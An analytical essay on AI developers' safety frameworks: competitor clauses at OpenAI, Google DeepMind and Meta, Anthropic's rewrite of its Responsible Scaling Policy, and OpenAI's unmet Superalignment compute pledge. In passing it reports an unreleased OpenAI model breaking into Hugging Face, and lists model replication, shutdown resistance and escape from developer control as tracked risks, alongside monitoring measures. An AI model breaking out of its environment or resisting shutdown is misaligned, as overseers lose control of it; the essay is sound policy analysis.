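The same revision changed other parts of the framework for reasons unrelated to competitors. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement among the dangers it tracks with capability thresholds. It moved two others to a list of topics for further research because it considered the threat models immature: a model's ability to act alone for long periods, and its ability to replicate and resist shutdown. It chose to handle political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service. But it also promised more detail on how it would design safeguards and check that they worked.

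### Google DeepMind's shifting condition

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had no clause about competitors. The company added one in version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, the day Google deleted its weapons pledge. Under that clause, the company's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Google DeepMind's clause was broader than OpenAI's. OpenAI would have to identify a particular developer with a dangerous model and weak safeguards, while Google DeepMind could point to the general state of the industry. Its framework did not specify how many organisations had to adopt similar protocols, or how similar they had to be, so a rival reading it could not have worked out whether the condition was already met.

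Google DeepMind removed that sentence in version 3.0, in September 2025. The remaining text mainly concerns security against model theft. The company may adjust its recommended security levels if its model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing what is already available elsewhere.

The removal strengthened the framework, because Google DeepMind could no longer cite the rest of the industry as a reason not to adopt the protocols as a whole. But the framework still describes some safeguards as effective for society only if "all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This does not permit Google DeepMind to drop those safeguards, though the company could cite it to justify a future amendment. Google DeepMind also did not promise to announce an adjustment or to stay ahead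 of the weaker model. Version 3.0 was still current when METR compared the frameworks in December 2025.

### Thresholds with a competitor clause inside them

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, defines a model's danger by comparison with other models. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches this threshold if it cannot reduce the risk.

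Meta's promise to stop applies only if no other model could enable the same scenario, so it may never apply if another company has such a model. Two companies using this test could each train an equally dangerous model, and each could correctly conclude that the catastrophe might happen without its model. Neither model would count as "critical", though the danger would be greater with two such models than with one.

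Courts have faced a similar problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions reject that argument and hold every owner liable. AI companies could face similar claims, particularly if they recognised a risk and installed safeguards, then weakened them because a competitor had weakened its own.

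It is unclear how Meta applies its test in practice, and its lower thresholds depend on how much a model helps an attacker, not on whether that help is unique. When a model falls below the critical threshold, Meta weighs its benefits as well as its risks in deciding how to release it. Microsoft's framework considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon measures help beyond "publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models. With baselines like these, a permissive release by Meta could give other companies grounds to lower their own safeguards.

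### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

The latest OpenAI text known to contain a competitor clause may soon be replaced, because the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026. One reason was Astra's progress towards the "Critical" threshold. Another, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), was that a different unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dates from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building.

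The measures OpenAI announced that day tightened its safeguards. They included monitoring that samples every token (fragment of text) a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its more capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented the changes as a response to the growing risks of its models, not to a competitor's conduct.

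Two weeks later, when OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's approach to containing, testing and monitoring models. The company does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of that month, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether OpenAI will keep the clause.

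OpenAI also has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce them. The rules for deciding what is acceptable contain no exception for competitors' behaviour, so OpenAI would have to satisfy them even if it loosened its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. This may not constrain OpenAI much, since the company itself decides which risks are acceptable.

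### Three judgements a company would have to make

Before using a competitor clause for the reasons Anthropic and OpenAI gave, a company has to judge whether the competitor's model is dangerous enough, whether the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and whether loosening its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks do not explain how companies would make these judgements.

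A company invoking such a clause could overestimate what its competitor's model can do. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. OpenAI made a more serious mistake in 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

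A competitor has far less information. Press releases and technical reports may be incomplete, exaggerate performance or use tests that are hard to compare. Companies have sometimes helped by collaborating on evaluations. In late 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a shared measure based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and the company published its own progress on it. A shared measure could show that two models are about equally capable overall, but not whether either could help a novice make a biological weapon.

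**The competitor's safeguards.** A company may underestimate what its competitor has done. Developers keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and testing a finished model from outside may not reveal them. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's.

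**The effect on total risk.** Even a company that got both comparisons right could be wrong about the consequences. For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only under certain conditions:

- Attackers must already know about the competitor's unprotected model. Many might know only the more famous one, and would benefit if its maker loosened its safeguards.
- They must be able to switch to the unprotected model easily. Running a downloadable model can take equipment and skill that an attacker lacks.
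- They must gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because models have different strengths that an attacker could combine.

For accidents, the condition is even harder to meet. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users to that harm, however careless the first company was.

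The argument is weakest for loss of control, where a model escapes or acts against its developer. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two independent ones almost double the chance, to 1.99%, and four raise it to about 3.9%. Those figures could be too low if escaped models made each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to overrate a competitor's model, underrate the competitor's safeguards and play down the effect on total risk, because each of these mistakes helps justify loosening its own safeguards.

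### How one company can lower the safeguards of four

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, each have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and each promises to match the weakest of the four. D then breaks its promise and cuts its safeguards to 3. The other three can now go down to 3 without breaking theirs. Once they do, D complies with the wording again, because it is no weaker than anyone else.

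A different rule would change the result. The table shows how low A, B and C could go.

| Rule for A, B and C | After D cuts to 3 | After D cuts again, to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 8 whatever D does | 8 | 8 |
| Match the weakest | 3 | 1 |
| Match the weakest, but never go below 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay one point above D | 4 | 2 |

The floor of 6 keeps the other three from falling any lower, however reckless D becomes. The rule of staying one point above D, which resembles OpenAI's condition, lets them keep falling as D falls, though never to D's level.

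Requiring each company to stay above its competitors protects better against honest mistakes than letting it match them. Suppose all four companies start at 8, but each underrates the others' safeguards by one point. Under the matching rule, each believes the others are at 7 and cuts its own safeguards to 7. The same error then takes them to 6, and eventually to zero, although nobody has broken a promise. If each company had to stay one point above the level it believed the others had, all four would remain at 8. The margin has to be at least as large as the error. With an error of two points and a margin of one, every company would still lose a point in each round.

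Standards can also erode gradually. If a company adds 5% to total risk and considers that too small to matter, the next company can add 5% to the new total for the same reason. After ten such decisions, total risk is 63% higher. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of similar "risk creep". OpenAI's test of whether an increase is "meaningful" would prevent this only if OpenAI also counted the earlier increases.

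Safety rules in other industries tend to hold new systems to a higher standard. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so each improvement can raise the standard for the next system. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline weaken its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biosecurity is a closer parallel, because a laboratory may add little risk by working with a virus that many others already handle. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, which can set the minimum standard that the AI clauses lack.

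European AI rules might eventually provide one. So far, the EU's Code of Practice seems to let companies compare their security with that of openly available models. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether companies may use competitors as the baseline for other safeguards.

### The case for a competitor clause

Strict safeguards on one model may achieve little if an equally capable model has none. Suppose 100 people want to misuse AI to plan an attack, and 90 of them could easily switch to an unprotected model. A careful company's safeguards would stop at most ten of them. That could still be very valuable, but the company might reasonably ask whether the money would do more good if spent elsewhere, such as on helping potential victims defend themselves.

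The safeguards can also be expensive. OpenAI's complaint about the cost of its 2026 pause suggests as much, though none of the frameworks gives cost as a reason for its clause. Williams and colleagues note that caution can have commercial benefits. It may attract customers and staff, prepare a company for regulation and protect its reputation after an accident. These benefits make a company less likely to need the clause, though they may not cover the cost of delaying a major model.

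A clause might even discourage a competitor from lowering its safeguards. If D knows that A, B and C will follow, it can expect to lose its cost advantage quickly. This works only if D cares more about that advantage than about the savings themselves, and if the others respond soon enough to remove it. The deterrent also depends on the companies threatening to make the public less safe.

The clauses also make pledges more honest, because a company that would abandon its safeguards under competitive pressure misleads its rivals less by saying so than by promising unconditionally to keep them. A government that reads OpenAI's clause knows to watch the least careful developer as well as OpenAI. Google DeepMind's sentence of February 2025 was much less informative, because "may depend" did not reveal what would change the company's behaviour.

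### Whether any company has used its clause

No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. Williams and colleagues described the clauses in detail in October 2025 but reported no case of a company using one. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to use its clause in 2026, when Astra reached the "Critical" threshold and the new monitoring took up computing power, but it announced stronger safeguards instead.

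OpenAI might have struggled to meet its own conditions anyway. It admitted that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, so it could hardly claim to have rigorously confirmed that a competitor's safeguards were weaker.

The lack of announcements is only modest evidence that companies haven't used the clauses. OpenAI promised to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, so its silence suggests it hasn't made one, if it keeps that promise. Google DeepMind made no similar commitment about its security levels. Meta might apply its test without having anything to announce, because it would make the comparison during an ordinary risk assessment and conclude that its model was below the threshold.

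Companies can also loosen their safeguards by amending their frameworks, which is easier than using these clauses. OpenAI could amend its framework without investigating a competitor, defending its findings in public or staying more protective than that competitor, all of which its clause requires.

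## Replacing a whole policy: Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic took that easier route on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It had previously promised to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough, but it now promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. It kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish much more about the risks of its models.

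### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

The first RSP, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to complete them later. Anthropic has since said it wanted the policy to make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and to encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. It also expected that no company could implement some of the strictest safeguards alone, but hoped that by the time models needed them, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help.

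Version 2.0, in October 2024, gave Anthropic more flexibility. A model that could survive and copy itself without human help would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic also dropped a rule that its tests should leave a sixfold "buffer" before a dangerous threshold. It had already admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer. But it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic's changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), describes the revision as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

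Version 2.1, released in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and split the threshold for AI research in two. Anthropic also abandoned a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. That is probably true, but the old rule had required Anthropic to decide in advance what the next danger would look like.

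Six weeks later, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in version 2.2 because, it said, ASL-3 was mainly about large numbers of people getting dangerous help from an unguarded model. It thought a trick for getting round the safeguards was more likely to cause that than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month.

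Each of these revisions loosened some details but kept the main promise. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the company's old obligations into the second group. The table draws on the policy texts and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies for GovAI's research blog.

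| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment | No training or release without adequate safeguards, subject to a competitor clause | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for higher thresholds | Required of Anthropic, but never clearly defined | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, recommended to the whole industry |
| Security against theft by states | Required of Anthropic at higher thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
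| AI research | Two thresholds: doing an entry-level researcher's job, and dramatically speeding up progress | One threshold: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Reports | Capability and safeguards reports | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |
| Safety goals | Broad standards for future models | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
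| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Required for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models |
| Competitors' better safeguards | No comparable promise | "Significant effort" to match them if the cost is similar or lower |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers (separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers) and controls on which trusted customers can be exempted. It also kept its rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses and its measures against theft. It promises to maintain or improve all of these whatever its competitors do, though specific measures may change. It will also add protections at least as strong against the model helping with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

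The old policy would have required its next security standard for those new weapons. That standard corresponded to Security Level 4 (SL4) on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe SL4 as protection against states stealing model weights. Anthropic still thinks a developer with such a model would probably need roughly that level of security, but it no longer promises to provide it.

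When Anthropic merged the two AI research thresholds, it removed an obligation that was close to taking effect. Version 2.2 required the company to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

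### When Anthropic now promises to delay

The two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. The first applies only once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and the second only once it has one. For now, "highly capable" means that the model crosses the AI research threshold.

The first applies if Anthropic is in the lead and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and delaying shrinks that lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to finish its safeguards, its competitors could catch up before it was ready, and it would no longer have to wait.

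The second promise applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. The promise does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make that argument.

A third promise, to match a competitor's better safeguards, comes with a statement that Anthropic will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

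The next table shows how the old and new rules would apply to a highly capable model whose safeguards were not ready, assuming that Anthropic would have kept to version 2.2, including the competitor clause.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Delay until safeguards are adequate | Delay until safeguards are adequate or the lead is gone |
| All close competitors are demonstrably careful | Delay until safeguards are adequate | Delay until safeguards match theirs |
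| A close competitor is demonstrably careless | Delay, unless Anthropic invoked the clause | No promise to delay |
| Nobody outside a close competitor knows how good its safeguards are | Delay, unless Anthropic concluded they were weaker | No promise to delay |

The last row may be the most important, because companies know so little about each other's safeguards. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards until it had a reason to lower them. Now it has to delay only if it has evidence about its competitors, so a lack of information leaves it freer to proceed.

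The promises to delay do not cover biological weapons. A model that helped a team of experts design a new pathogen would not count as highly capable unless it also crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic would still be committed to applying its ASL-3 protections, but Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to keep even its unconditional promises.

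In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to the appendix in version 3.1 saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the appendix does not cover. The company presented this as a clarification, which seems right. Anthropic was always free to pause, and it can still decide not to after considering it.

### How the thresholds moved afterwards

The AI research threshold decides when Anthropic might have to delay, so small changes to its definition matter a great deal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross it. The first is that models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further.

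In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so a normal year's progress is a ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In the July revision, Anthropic also settled a difficult case. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI's help, and that AI researchers bring it back up to the usual ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress relative to what it would have been, but the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this does not count as doubling, arguing that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and that a steady trend gives little reason to expect one. Yet a company in this position would rely heavily on AI for its research, and could have no obligation to delay unless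 the AI could also replace its entire research staff.

Readers can also use the text of version 3.4 to judge the change Anthropic made in May to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team make weapons "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The weapon now need only have the potential to be about as bad as COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists throughout the weapon's design and use, which makes it harder. A model that gave experts a great deal of help with the worst imaginable pathogen, but could not replace such a specialist, would have crossed the old threshold and might not cross the new one.

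In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. The Swedish article, written by an AI and checked by an editor, also says that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised a race towards AI that can build itself. This suggests that the activated part may concern the AI research threshold, but does not establish it. Even if a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to delay only if its competitors' positions also met the conditions in the appendix.

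### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic has mainly replaced its promise to stop with one to explain why it is carrying on. Each Risk Report must describe the dangers, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic must then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by competitors' models.

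Anthropic may decide that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but justify going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, meaning that its own systems add little to the risk others already create. In that case, its public report must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether to approve it.

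This is stricter than the old competitor clause in one respect, because Anthropic must now publish its comparison with competitors. But Anthropic can still change the safeguards described in a Risk Report if it reports the change later, though it promises a "strong attempt" not to let lasting changes raise the risk significantly.

Outside reviewers cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone who works there, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. But a review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. When version 3.0 came out, none of Anthropic's models required one. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, which is an improvement because the trust can act before a model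 reaches the threshold.

Anthropic's employees are another check, since they can object if the public version of a report hides too much. In February the company promised to share the full text with all staff who hold a regular clearance. In July it reduced this to at least 200 people, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. Anthropic had grown and wanted to protect sensitive details, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading omission.

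The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that Anthropic describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". One goal is to keep central records of all important AI development and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. Another is to draft a "regulatory ladder" of rules that grow stricter as risks increase. Anthropic will try not to weaken a goal merely because the company cannot reach it.

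The early results are encouraging but limited. By April 2026, Anthropic had met its goal of launching "moonshot" research projects on security, though this only required starting them. Its red-teaming goal was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could meet it. It wanted an in-house method of finding weaknesses that matched the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic says it met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. The company set the test and judged the result itself.

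### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement.

One reason was that Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but passing those tests doesn't show that the models are dangerous. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

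This ambiguity is a good reason to doubt that a company could use its thresholds to persuade governments, as Anthropic had hoped. It is less clearly a reason to drop the pause commitment. When Anthropic was unsure in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and by its own account this worked at a reasonable cost. But the next set of safeguards might take years to build, and a company that applies them whenever it is in doubt could then pause for years over a danger that doesn't exist.

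Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic expected. Anthropic said US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, with little federal progress on safety. California, New York and the European Union had started to require safety frameworks, and Anthropic took some credit for that. But most of those rules concern transparency and do little to stop a competitor from training a dangerous model while Anthropic waits.

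The third reason was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5, RAND's highest standard, which is meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is strong evidence about SL5, but the standard Anthropic moved from its obligations to its recommendations was SL4, one level below. Reaching SL4 may also be too slow or expensive for a company in a close race, but the RAND quotation doesn't show that.

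All three reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that if a careful developer stops and the others do not, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was giving up the commitment in anticipation of the problem.

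The argument depends on Anthropic remaining the careful developer after it stops waiting. A critic of the rewrite objected that a company is careful only while it acts carefully, so Anthropic would become less careful if it matched a reckless competitor's pace. The objection is fair, although Anthropic could still do better than that competitor on safeguards that don't slow it down, such as the ASL-3 protections.

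### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0. He had worked with METR in 2023 on the idea behind such policies, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the RSP as his main responsibility. When the rewrite came out, he defended it at length in a personal capacity, going further than the company's announcement. He was glad about most of the changes and said he had been pushing for them for about a year.

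Karnofsky argued that the RSP was a first attempt at something new and Anthropic had always been able to revise it. He wanted to give companies a reason to work quickly on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Persuading companies to stop on their own was never a central aim of his. METR's original proposal had recommended an exception for cases where less careful developers rushed ahead.

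His other main argument was about incentives. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would set the company back badly and, he thought, do little for the public. That put the company under enormous pressure to conclude that its models were not so dangerous. Karnofsky had felt this pressure, though he did not think it had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements. He expected the company to find it easier to describe the risks honestly without that requirement.

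The problem he describes is real, but it affects any rule that penalizes a company for what it finds. Version 3.0 has a milder form of it, since declaring a model highly capable can lead to outside review or a delay. Anthropic could instead have let an outside party decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would have reduced the temptation without removing the penalty.

Karnofsky credited the ASL-3 standard, which required many departments to cooperate, with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The target was difficult but achievable. Staff had no such sense of direction about ASL-4, he thought, because its requirements were so far out of reach that they left staff to either gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope the threshold stayed far away. He expected people to achieve more with goals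 they believed they could meet, even without the threat of a pause.

He considered waiting to change the old promise until it was about to bind, but decided that this would look worse and that other companies would learn they could drop a safety commitment the moment it became inconvenient. This reasoning has some merit, and acting early also gave outsiders time to adjust before any model reached the higher thresholds. But the company gave no warning of the rewrite itself, announcing version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

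### The Pentagon deadline

Version 3.0 appeared in the same week as a Pentagon deadline in the dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Because of the timing, people might suspect that the government pressured the company into dropping its pause commitment.

Neither the announcement nor the new policy mentions the Pentagon. Karnofsky said he had been working on the change for about a year, and denied that it was a response to any recent discovery about the prospects for regulation. The rewrite also would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The dispute was about what the military could do with Anthropic's models, which the company governs through its usage policy and contracts, whereas the pause commitment was about whether Anthropic could train and release models. The deadline might have influenced the choice of date, but there is little reason to think it caused the change.

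### What people believed about the promise

Critics objected less to Anthropic revising the policy than to what its staff had said about it. Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He had been asking them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities, which he thought it had broken. By his account, they replied that any such promise had been vague, but that the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold them to.

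Habryka accepted that staff had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but said nobody had mentioned to him making it conditional on other companies. If Anthropic had meant to keep the promise only as long as competitors made similar ones, he argued, it could easily have said so. He also denied that a company has committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In his view, an honest description would have been that the RSP was an internal plan that Anthropic published for transparency and might abandon.

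An Anthropic employee who had publicly defended the original policy replied that he had only claimed it was clear about when the company would pause, and that Anthropic's later change to the text did not make his claim false. That is true, but people who ask when a company will pause usually want to predict what it will do, so they need to know how likely the company is to keep the rule.

Another critic said that people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what, and who had acted on it. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

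These are recollections of private conversations, and Habryka's is the only detailed account on record. They are credible because they closely fit Karnofsky's concession. Karnofsky was defending his own work and his employer, so he had strong reason to deny the impression if he could.

### GovAI researchers' mixed verdict

Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 rather negatively at first and became more positive as they studied it, but they still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation and might have led regulators to intervene. A pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious. They doubted that a Risk Report would have the same effect, even if it admitted the risk was too high.

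This worried them less than it worried others, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and they knew about the competitor clause. They saw three options for the company. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but invoke the clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

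Anthropic could also have published Risk Reports and a Roadmap while keeping the old commitment for as long as it could. Karnofsky rejected that option because he thought two competing sets of plans would confuse the staff who had to carry them out. That is a practical objection, and a company that placed more weight on its credibility might have accepted some confusion.

Williams and Freund also wanted Anthropic to commit to more things within its control, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing the most capable models. They thought it was doing less to get stronger regulation than its own argument called for, since a company that can't act alone has strong reason to press for rules that bind everyone. And they feared that competitors would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

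### Whether a right to amend settles the dispute

Anthropic did not break the terms of its policy by changing it. The policy allowed amendments, and Anthropic had not declared that any model had crossed the thresholds that would have forced a pause. The company also made the change openly, when it could have waited until a model was ready for release.

Having the right to change the policy does not make the change consistent with what Anthropic had promised. A bank might advertise a savings account with a guaranteed rate but reserve the right in its conditions to change any term. If it later cuts the rate, it has kept to the contract, but customers can reasonably complain that the advertisement misled them. Whether they have a good case depends on what the bank told them the right was for.

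Anthropic said it would revise the RSP as it learned more about risks and safeguards. That notice covers much of what it changed in versions 2.0 to 2.2, and part of version 3.0, such as replacing rigid lists of controls. It less clearly covers the change to the pause commitment, which the company had singled out in October 2024 as the part it was maintaining while the rest became more flexible. Readers could fairly conclude that Anthropic might revise the details but would keep the commitment.

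The competitor clause is better evidence for Anthropic's side, because it showed that the commitment had never been unconditional. But the clause gave Anthropic no general permission to go ahead when it was simply unsure about a competitor's safeguards, and version 3.0 contains no promise to delay in that case. The new policy therefore removed some protection that the old one had provided, even with all its exceptions.

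The rewrite was therefore a reversal, and Anthropic bears some responsibility for how much it surprised people. The extent of that responsibility depends on what its staff said. Karnofsky agrees with the critics that the company gave a stronger impression than its text supported, as do Williams and Freund, who add that it failed to correct that impression. A company that wants to keep its right to amend a pledge can avoid giving such an impression by naming, when it makes the pledge, the circumstances in which it would give it up. Anthropic now does so for delays, but this means it promises much less.

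## Promises left unmet, and how outsiders track them

Readers could compare version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy with the previous version and see what the company had removed. When a company instead lets a pledge lapse, the wording stays the same. To show that the pledge has lapsed, outsiders have to find out what the company did, and companies keep much of that private.

Some lapses are much easier to detect than others. If a company promises to publish a document by a certain date, anyone can check whether it did. If it promises to spend its own resources on something, usually only its staff know whether it did. And if the promise has no clear deadline, the company can always say that it hasn't finished yet.

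### OpenAI's promised fifth

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, which aimed to find ways within four years to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort a share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, led the team.

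The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it had never received anything close to 20%. At its quarterly reviews of computing budgets, OpenAI gave the team far less than that, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews.

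Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had been short from the start. Tech Brew, citing a later New Yorker investigation, reported that the team got only 1% or 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

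It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never settled how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. By the time the team closed, it should have received a little over 4% of the computing power secured by July 2023 if OpenAI was spreading the total evenly, but even 1% could have been on schedule if most of it was due at the end.

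OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* dedicated the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It described the new team as the company's main bet, but said many other teams would contribute. OpenAI could therefore also count work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge, and the four-year period doesn't end until July 2027.

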